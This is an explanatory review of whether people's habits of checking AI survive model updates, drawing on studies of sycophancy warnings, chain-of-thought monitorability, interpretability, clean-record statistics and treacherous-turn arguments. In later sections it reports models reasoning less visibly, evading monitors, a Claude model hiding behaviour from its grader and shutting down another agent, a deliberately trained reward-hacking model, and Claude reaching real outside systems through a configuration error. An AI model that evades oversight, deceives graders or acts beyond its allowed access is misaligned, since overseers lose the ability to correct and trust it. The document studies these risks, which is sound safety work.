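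An agreed meaning may also disappear when the conversation ends. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes a researcher who had to restore it at the start of every session from files he kept himself. One file recorded what he and the AI had settled, and another recorded how they would work together.

### Public names for failures

Some words for AI failures have spread widely, including "hallucination" and "sycophancy", which means a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Shared names make it easier for people to report problems and warn each other. It is less clear whether they also help people catch errors.

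*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews objections to calling chatbots' false statements "hallucinations". In psychology, the word refers to perceiving something that isn't there, but a chatbot that invents a reference hasn't misperceived anything. The word could therefore mislead people about why chatbots make false statements. These arguments are about the word's meaning and aren't evidence that another word would help people find more false statements.

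People seem to distinguish hallucinations from other mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), they were less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after a hallucination than after an ordinary factual error. But the study used a different example for each kind of error, so the examples may have mattered more than the category. Trusting a chatbot less also doesn't mean detecting its errors better. Someone who comes to doubt every answer, like one participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey, is no better at deciding which ones to check.

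Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test for sycophancy in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw a version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

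Both warning banners about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates are still compatible with a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's sense of being right, which is as large as the banners' biggest effect on trust. The banners also described sycophancy without using the word, so the experiment tests the effect of explaining the idea more than the effect of teaching the term.

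*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives more reason to think that knowing about sycophancy helps. It simulated users who updated their beliefs perfectly as they talked to a chatbot. Those who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of falsehoods much less often, though they weren't immune. They inferred from its replies how sycophantic it was and discounted its claims accordingly. Real people can't make that calculation exactly, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants don't seem to have even approximated it.

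Describing when a system fails is probably more useful than naming the failure. Someone who hears that a chatbot "often invents page numbers" knows what to look up, whereas the warning that it "hallucinates" applies to every answer. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends descriptions that are short, cover common or serious failures, and help people decide when and how to override the AI. Blanchard and colleagues cited this research as showing that such descriptions help people find errors. It is the best evidence here that shared language can improve checking, but it tested whole sentences about particular systems, not new words in public use.

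### New words for concepts that models use

Models may also use concepts that people have no words for. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the champion Lee Sedol. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the move reflected a general idea that people still don't understand. The paper argues that people need new words both for ideas like this and for human ideas that models misunderstand.

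People who favor new words for describing AI argue that these would be more practical than long descriptions in ordinary language. It would be clumsy to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", and a short word can be combined with others, as in "houseboat". A new word could also help prevent a common mistake. If researchers call something inside a model its idea of a "good" answer, they may assume that the model's standard matches theirs.

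Their method adds a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents that word inside the model. The rest of the model is unchanged, so it behaves as before when the word isn't used. One such word made Gemma, a small Google model, much more likely to write answers of the requested length. Another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from one to nine, Gemma normally kept choosing five or seven, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the new word, it tried many more numbers.

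A third word stood for a good answer by Gemma's own standard. Gemma rated answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the researchers asked for a lot of this quality, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked Gemma what its new words meant. Its synonyms for a word that produced one-sentence answers included "lack". The phrase "a lack answer" has no ordinary meaning in English, but when the researchers asked Gemma for one, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model.

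The researchers judged Gemma's descriptions by whether they produced the same behaviour as the new word. "Lack" does well on that test, although a person reading it would never guess that it meant "brief". The new words improve control over a model, but neither paper tested whether they help people predict its behaviour or detect its errors.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose teaching people such concepts through agentic interpretability, in which a model keeps track of what a person understands and helps them understand the model through conversation. Researchers could then test the person by asking them to predict the model's responses to new cases. That would be the right test, but the paper only proposes it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also warn that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior,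 and that the approach may fail with a model that deceives people.

The closest thing to a test with people comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters tried puzzles illustrating concepts that the chess program AlphaZero used, studied its solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often afterwards, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the grandmasters and 16 for the fourth, which would make 13 matches out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after.

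This suggests that experts can learn to predict a system that is better than they are. But the sample was tiny, there was no untrained control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without any new words, and learned to find AlphaZero's good moves, not its mistakes.

### What aviation and surgery suggest

Aviation and surgery have used standard language and trained norms to prevent errors for much longer. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. One crew had started its take-off without permission. It had radioed that it was "at take-off", which the controller understood to mean that the plane was waiting. Aviation authorities later reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off, and told crews and controllers to use "departure" otherwise. Pilots also read important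 instructions back so that controllers can catch misunderstandings.

The case for standard phrases is strong, but it comes mainly from accidents like this one rather than controlled trials. Crews also need more than clear words. In the same accident, the flight engineer asked whether the runway was clear, but the captain dismissed the question.

A few years later, airlines began to adopt crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, divide up work and challenge one another, whatever their rank. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better afterwards, but the review couldn't establish that it had made flying safer. Serious accidents are too rare to show the effect of one programme easily, and aircraft and procedures were improving at the same time.

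Deaths after surgery are more common, so hospitals can provide a better test. In 2010, Neily and colleagues reported on training for surgical teams in US veterans' hospitals. The training drew on crew resource management and included briefings before operations. Annual deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals that had introduced it and by 7% in 34 that hadn't yet. The researchers didn't assign hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

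The surgical checklist's record is more uneven. Teams using it pause at set points to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues compared results in eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals adopted it. Ontario later introduced checklists across the province, and in 2014 Urbach and colleagues published results from 101 hospitals there.

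| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The study of the original eight hospitals covered about 7,700 patients, and the Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations. Both changes in Ontario could be due to chance. The Ontario figures are consistent with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the near-halving in the original eight hospitals.

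The eight hospitals had no comparison group, and their staff knew that researchers were watching, so the early result probably exaggerated the benefit. In Ontario, hospitals reported their own use of the checklist, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. There is better evidence that the checklist can work from a 2015 trial, in which Haugen and colleagues introduced it in random order to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The benefit seems to depend on how teams use the checklist. If so, an employer that only makes staff tick a box marked "I have checked the AI's answer" should expect little benefit.

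The comparison between aviation and AI also has limits. Pilots and controllers learn the same phrases, and an authority keeps the meanings fixed and tests both groups. No authority does this for the instructions people give to AI, and a company can replace a model overnight, so the same words may then produce different behaviour. Crew resource management also depends on junior staff speaking up when a senior colleague is wrong, whereas a sycophantic model tends to agree with users even when they are wrong.

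Having an instruction read back is also less reassuring when an AI does it. When two AIs played the basket game in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the one choosing the baskets usually repeated its partner's description in full, but it sometimes still chose the wrong basket, even after the two had apparently cleared up a misunderstanding. People will therefore learn less from asking an agent to repeat an instruction than from checking what it does next.

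## What happens to learned habits when the AI changes

When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, people use the new model with habits they formed on the old one. The new model may be more capable, harder to understand, or both. Researchers have tested parts of each change in experiments, but claims about whether people's habits of checking survive these changes rest mostly on argument.

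### When a better AI makes a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about some of them.

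Suppose a job consists of 50 tasks of type A and 50 of type B. The old AI gets every A task right and 30 of the B tasks. Its user has learned this, so they check only the B tasks, where they catch and correct every error. The new AI gets 45 of each type right, and the user keeps the same habit:

| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| A tasks the AI gets right (unchecked) | 50 | 45 |
| B tasks the AI gets right (checked) | 30 | 45 |
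| Score of the AI alone | 80 | 90 |
| Errors the user finds and corrects | 20 | 5 |
| Score of the user and AI together | 100 | 95 |

The user has no obvious reason to change, because they check only the B tasks, where errors have fallen from 20 to five. The new AI therefore seems much better than the old one, but its five new errors are all in the other tasks, which nobody checks.

The fall in the team's score depends on how well the user checks. If the user caught only half of the errors in the B tasks, the score would rise from 90 to 92.5. With these numbers, the new AI lowers the score only for users who catch more than two-thirds of the errors in the tasks they check, and the loss is largest for those who catch the most. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39% of the hidden faults, so a better AI may help many users even if they never adjust to it.

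Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game. Online workers saw a series of box-like objects, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective, which the workers couldn't tell for themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or ask for a guaranteed right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn from feedback which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

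After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players got an updated Marvin that was right 85% of the time. When this version made no new kinds of mistake, players did better than they would have without the update. When it made mistakes on objects the old version had judged correctly, players did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin until they learned the new pattern.

A player who knew the old Marvin's pattern perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. In the worst case, all of the new Marvin's mistakes would fall on objects where the player had learned to trust its answers, and the same rule would earn 0.2 cents. That is less than the one cent a player would earn by accepting every answer, without knowing anything about Marvin. The players didn't necessarily face this worst case.

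Players recovered because they learned the right answer after every round. Many chatbot users don't get that feedback, so they might not recover after an update. Jones and colleagues found that people without such feedback barely responded to a chatbot's track record.

Developers can measure the problem in advance. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

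The new AI in the A and B example has a compatibility score of about 0.9. Bansal and colleagues trained simple programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions were more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Penalising new mistakes during training raised the scores, at first with little loss of accuracy. But using 25 times as much data is a drastic update, and smaller updates may cause fewer new mistakes. New mistakes also matter less to a user who still checks that kind of task.

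None of the experiments with language models described so far replaced the model partway through to see how people adjusted. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) comes closer, but it studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, not chatbots. The effect could be smaller with chatbots, because their errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares" and users have less exact knowledge of those errors to lose. It could be larger, because one update can change a chatbot's performance on hundreds of kinds of task at once.

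### Noticing that the AI has changed

People learn where a particular system fails. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), users gradually got better at asking for a new translation only when they needed one. An update can make this knowledge obsolete without users noticing. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

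In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) offer a hint about why. They reanalysed their earlier experiment, in which people had moved their estimates of an AI's accuracy about half as far as they should have. After learning whether the AI was right, people left their estimates unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change an estimate, they moved it almost as far as they should have. They were more likely to change it when the result surprised them.

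Some of the people who reported no change may have rounded their estimates or changed their minds too slightly to report it. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task, so the study didn't test how people respond when an AI is updated. But people who don't revise their estimates after most answers would probably be slow to notice a modest change in accuracy.

A long record with the old AI can also hide a change. Suppose someone checks 100 type A answers from the old AI and finds no errors, then checks 20 from the new AI and finds two. Their overall count is 118 right out of 120, or 98%. If they knew about the update and started a new count, it would be 18 out of 20, or 90%, which is the new AI's true accuracy on those tasks.

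This is a good reason for companies to announce updates, even when they can't say where the new errors are. Users who know about an update can spot-check work they had stopped checking. In the A and B example, checking ten of the A tasks at random would give them a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five new errors. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites research in which just telling people that a model had changed helped repair their trust after the model failed.

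### Why written reasoning helps, and why it may not last

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. On a hard problem, it does better if it writes down intermediate steps and builds on them, as people do when they multiply large numbers on paper. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that on hard enough tasks, this text becomes a necessary part of the computation. Anyone who can see the text can check it for mistakes or signs that the model intends to misbehave.

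*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper's many authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The opportunity is fragile because a model might come to need less text to reason, or might write text that reveals less about its reasoning.

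OpenAI has since studied both possibilities. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase models' control over their written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. Pachocki and colleagues call these imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

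The newest models fit that forecast. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that outside safety researchers raised the same concern about Astra, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that some newer models are also better at evading monitoring in tests.

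Users of the leading models already see at most a summary of the models' reasoning, so if that reasoning becomes harder to read, the first people affected will be the companies' own safety staff and the outside researchers who test the models.

### How well people read written reasoning

Even when people can see a model's reasoning, they may misunderstand how the model uses it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied two open models' written reasoning about school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted sentence.

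Eighty people with university degrees read sentences from AI models' reasoning and tried to pick which of four earlier sentences each one depended on. Over 50 questions, they were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. People scored 38% on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on reasoning from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

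One question shows why this was so hard. A model was working out how far a runner sprints in a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier line "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began planning its next step instead of stating the distance. Most readers would expect the later sentence to depend on the one that restates the problem, since that one gives the distance.

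The experiment shows that people are bad at guessing what makes a model write a particular sentence. This counts against using the text to work out why a model reached its answer and so predict what it will do next. The experiment doesn't show that people would miss a wrong sum or a plan to delete files, which they could spot without knowing how the sentences depend on each other.

Finding errors in long reasoning is also hard work. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried it found the text repetitive and overwhelming, and struggled to follow the argument where the model corrected itself or made a sudden jump. Some searched the web or compared the reasoning with what they already knew. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and explanations written afterwards, as easier to understand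 than the original. But these ratings measure how clear a text seems, and a clear summary can leave out the faulty step.

A model can answer correctly even when its written reasoning is faulty. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems whose written solutions a program could verify. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Other models, trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems, never wrote a valid solution but still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds. According to the paper, useful reasoning may have happened inside the models without appearing in the text.

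These models were purpose-built, and commercial ones may behave differently. The paper's warning about new conditions still matters when people carry habits over to new work, because reasoning that is sound on familiar tasks could be less reliable on unfamiliar ones. People who learned to trust a model's reasoning on easy tasks, where they could follow it, might keep trusting it on tasks where they can't.

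### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers may be able to replace some of the lost legibility by looking inside the model. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns those into new words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into English. Anthropic trained one copy of Claude to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scored higher when the rebuilt numbers were closer to the originals.

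When Claude was tested for destructive actions while coding, the translations suggested that it suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never said so. In ordinary conversations, the figure was under 1%. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an auditor look for it without seeing the training data. The auditor found it 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% with other tools.

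That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The translations sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Invented thoughts are harder to check than invented details about the text, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

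Another doubt is that a description could score well while meaning something different to a person, just as "a lack answer" worked as a request for brevity, because Anthropic scores descriptions by whether a copy of Claude can rebuild the numbers from them. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity is proving workable and that Anthropic already bases some monitors on it, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

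### Which habits are worth keeping

No experiment described so far has compared habits across models, so the case for keeping or dropping a habit rests on how the habit works. Knowledge of one model's typical errors should transfer worst to another model. A user who has learned that a chatbot invents page numbers may look up every page number a later model gives and never check its arithmetic.

Reading a model's reasoning to catch errors works only as long as the errors show up there. Suppose an old model makes ten errors, and eight of them show in its reasoning. Iris reads the reasoning and catches those eight, so two get through. Paul ignores the reasoning and runs his own tests, which find 60% of all errors, so four get through. A new model makes only five errors, but just one shows in its reasoning. Now four errors get past Iris and two get past Paul.

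Iris had the better habit for the old model but has the worse one for the new model. The signs of trouble she sees have also fallen from eight to one, while the errors have only halved, so she will probably overestimate how much the new model has improved.

Independent checks like Paul's should last longer, because they test the work itself and don't depend on the model showing its reasoning. Running a program or opening the cited source is as informative with a new model as with an old one. But some harder work will have no easy test, and some tests require skills people may have lost.

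The other habit worth keeping is noticing when conditions change. A new model, an unfamiliar kind of task or a new permission for an agent is a reason to check more for a while, including work that used to be safe to leave unchecked. This takes little extra effort, because people can go back to checking less if they find nothing wrong. Noticing changes also helps people who trust AI too little. Someone who learned to doubt early chatbots and never tests a newer one may keep rejecting good answers.

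### Direct evidence on carry-over

None of the studies described so far follows the same people from one generation of AI to the next and measures how many of the new system's errors they catch, though a few come close. The Tübingen survey followed the same Americans for ten months but measured their preferences. The research on Codeforces covered users from 2018 to 2025, as AI changed enormously, but measured their own programming skill. According to Anthropic's internal records, engineers stepped in less often as its coding agent improved, but the records don't include how many serious errors they missed.

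There is slightly more evidence that trust carries over, since people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. But an estimate isn't a habit of checking, and the tasks all used the same simulated AI within one session.

A direct test would randomly assign people to either months of practice with an older model or no practice. Everyone would then use a new model with planted errors, some typical of the old model and some not. If the practised group caught more of both kinds than the other group, a general habit of checking would have carried over. If they caught more of the old kind but fewer of the new, they would mainly have learned the old model's faults. Telling a random half of each group how the new model differed would show whether a warning is enough to make people check for errors the old model didn't typically make.

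## Whether early experience makes advanced AI safer

There is no direct evidence on whether habits formed with today's AI carry over to later systems, so the case that early experience makes advanced AI safer rests mainly on argument. Much of the disagreement is about how different later systems will be. If they fail in the same ways as today's systems, only less often, years of practice should help. If they can hide their failures or do irreparable damage, practice with weaker systems may help little, or even give people false confidence.

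### Releasing AI gradually

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the best-known argument for learning through use. OpenAI uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems because it thought a gradual transition would be safer than a sudden one. People would see the benefits and problems for themselves, governments would have time to regulate, and society could work out what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI doubted that anyone could plan all this in advance, because most expert predictions had been wrong.

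The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later came to expect steady improvement instead of one dramatic breakthrough, and wanted to learn about safety from the systems it already had.

For early experience to make advanced AI safer, people have to learn about as fast as the systems change. Suppose a hospital takes two years to discover a model's typical errors, write procedures for them and train its staff. If a new model arrives every year, the hospital's procedures and training will always be based on a model that has already been replaced. More general habits, such as checking sources, would still help.

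AI progress has been speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Companies also have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, so the public is gaining experience with weaker systems than the ones that may matter most.

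OpenAI anticipated some of this in its 2023 post. It warned that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and said it would change its release plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. According to the version reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, because they expected an early start to leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump in capability.

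By June 2026, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki expected that AI systems doing AI research would set the pace of progress within a few years. They wanted an international organisation that could help slow development when society or safety research fell behind. This is a sensible addition to the original argument, but in making it they concede that gradual release may not stay gradual by itself.

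Companies can also allow more time for safety work by holding a model back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, so that they could work on defences against hacking. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says many companies secured their systems in that time. He was answering criticism of Anthropic and gave no figures. If his account is right, it is stronger evidence for giving early access to people who can fix problems than for learning through general use.

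The argument for gradual release would look much weaker if people kept making the same serious mistakes with each new model. Experiments suggest this could happen, since users who got no feedback failed to learn from a chatbot's record. But a fall in accidents wouldn't show that people had learned, because better models make fewer errors even if their users stay the same.

### Adapting through use

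In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have more time. They distinguish progress in AI from its spread through the economy, which they expect to take decades because organisations must change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to perform well on less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

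Altman and Pachocki make a similar comparison with cars, which became widely beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. But most car crashes harm only a few people, so a country can learn from thousands of them. The comparison fits AI mistakes that harm a few people, such as bad advice to one patient, better than a failure that affects everybody at once.

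A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI could have large effects without first spreading through the economy. A company can use a new model in its own research long before hospitals or courts adopt it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a few companies can greatly speed up AI development this way, slow adoption elsewhere gives society less time than it seems to.

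Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about an important part of their argument if organisations often gave new systems control of high-stakes decisions within months, without first trying them on lower-stakes ones. The evidence from programming is mixed, because many people have turned off the permission checks on their coding agents, but much of the agents' work is easy to undo. Their argument would be stronger if medicine and infrastructure still required long trials even as AI research sped up.

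### Building better habits into today's tools

Some designers argue that the tools people use now will shape how they work with much more capable AI. In their view, people need tools that make them use their own judgement now if they want to keep it later. The chat window became the standard format with little research into whether it was a good way to work with a language model.

One alternative is to split an argument into separate claims and show which ones depend on which. The AI drafts and revises each claim, and the person decides whether it matches what they meant. People need to make that decision even when a computer can check the work, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove.

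Such a tool could improve work today without affecting later systems. Forethought argues that early defaults tend to persist, which gives some reason to expect a lasting effect, but agents have already changed the way many people use AI. A design that requires approval at every step could also bring back the fatigue that made people approve dangerous commands.

Researchers could test the idea by having people use a tool like this for several months and then switch to an ordinary agent. If those participants checked the agent's work no better than people who had only used chatbots, the tool's design would have helped them only while they were using it.

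### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. If it fails at a rate of p, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. In general:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

If the agent's true failure rate were above 0.1%, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This is useful but may not be enough, because at a rate of 0.1%, an agent doing a million tasks a day would have 1,000 serious failures a day. To support a rate below one in a million, people would need about three million trials without a failure.

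The calculation assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only one in five, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

It also assumes that future tasks will be like past ones. The agent might never misbehave on ordinary tasks, but cheat 10% of the time when cheating would bring a reward and nobody would notice. If only three of the 3,000 tasks offered such an opportunity, it would have a 73% chance of a clean record. If its owner then gives it wider access and the opportunity comes up in one task out of ten, the failure rate rises to 1%, ten times the upper bound, although the agent hasn't changed. Only three of the earlier tasks were relevant, and three clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 63% on such tasks.

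Incentives can matter in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on tests but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Thousands of ordinary conversations could have gone well without revealing this behavior.

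Changing models creates another problem, because the new model hasn't done any of the 3,000 tasks. The old model's record is relevant only to the extent that the two models behave alike, which is what people need to find out.

Real records are harder to interpret than this, because it's often unclear which trials to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

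Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. That gives one incident in 120 million transcripts, although the first stage of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million for closer review. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000. This rate is about 2,500 times the first, and may still be too low if Claude lacked a real opportunity in most of those tests.

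The earlier search also missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but wasn't discovered until August. Whether a record shows any failures can therefore depend on where people have looked. And because Claude had been told it was in a simulation, the incidents are weak evidence of what it would do if it knew the systems were real.

### Systems that behave well while they are weak

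Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a case in which a record of good behaviour would mislead people, however long it was. A system with harmful aims might realise that people would shut it down or change it if it pursued those aims, so it would cooperate until it was too powerful for them to do either. Bostrom calls the change in behaviour a treacherous turn. People should then expect both safe and dangerous systems to behave well under supervision.

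Bostrom imagines how early experience could make advanced AI more dangerous. Early self-driving cars and military drones cause accidents, and smarter versions cause fewer. After years of this, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. They have good evidence for that conclusion, but all of it comes from systems too weak to benefit from deceiving them.

How much a clean record should reassure people depends on how often a deceptive system would give itself away. Suppose they start with a 10% suspicion that a system has hidden aims, and a safe system would never arouse suspicion. After 3,000 clean trials, their suspicion should be:

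| How often a deceptive system gives itself away | Chance that it passes 3,000 trials | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 10% |
| Once in 100,000 trials | 97% | 9.7% |
| Once in 10,000 trials | 74% | 7.6% |
| Once in 1,000 trials | 5% | 0.5% |

The best reply to Bostrom is that real systems would probably belong in the bottom row for a while. Before a system could deceive people reliably, it would spend some time doing it badly, and people would catch it. Researchers do notice recent models misbehaving. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology news site, reports that Claude Mythos 5 shut down another agent in a controlled experiment where several agents competed. Researchers also saw it hide unwanted behaviour from the system that was grading it.

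Another reply comes from research on how models fail. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes work by Anthropic researchers who measured how consistent a model's errors were over many attempts at the same problem. Errors became less consistent as tasks got harder. The researchers concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

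Kinne objects that the work compared models with known answers to test questions, but the most important decisions often have no known answer. The finding also doesn't settle Bostrom's argument, because a model may make scattered errors on hard mathematics and still behave well whenever it recognises that people are watching, which could be a much easier task.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned its models may detect tests more consistently than researchers believe. If so, clumsy deception may be harder to catch than the best reply to Bostrom assumes, and the failures researchers see may come mostly from models that did not detect the test.

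The treacherous turn predicts good behaviour beforehand, but researchers can still look for evidence against it by planting hidden aims in models and seeing whether auditors find them. If auditors nearly always succeeded, and kept succeeding as the models became more capable, a long deception would be much less likely. The auditor in Anthropic's experiment with translated internal activity usually failed, so this evidence doesn't yet count against Bostrom.

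### The first system that could overpower people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that even honest and careful learning from weaker systems could fail. As long as an AI can't overpower the people in charge of it, they can survive their mistakes and correct them. Once it can, they may not survive a serious mistake. Everything they know about safety will come from AIs that couldn't overpower them, but it has to work on the first attempt with one that can.

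Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test its parts on the ground, but they can't reach it for repairs after launch, and probes have failed because conditions in space differed from those in the tests. However good AI tests become, they will differ from real use in one way, because nobody can safely give a system a real chance to overpower everyone to see what it does.

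A critic can reply that there may be no single moment like this. A system's power depends both on its abilities and on what people let it control, and people can extend that control in small steps. They could also use other AI systems to monitor it. Each new model might then be enough like the last for most lessons to carry over.

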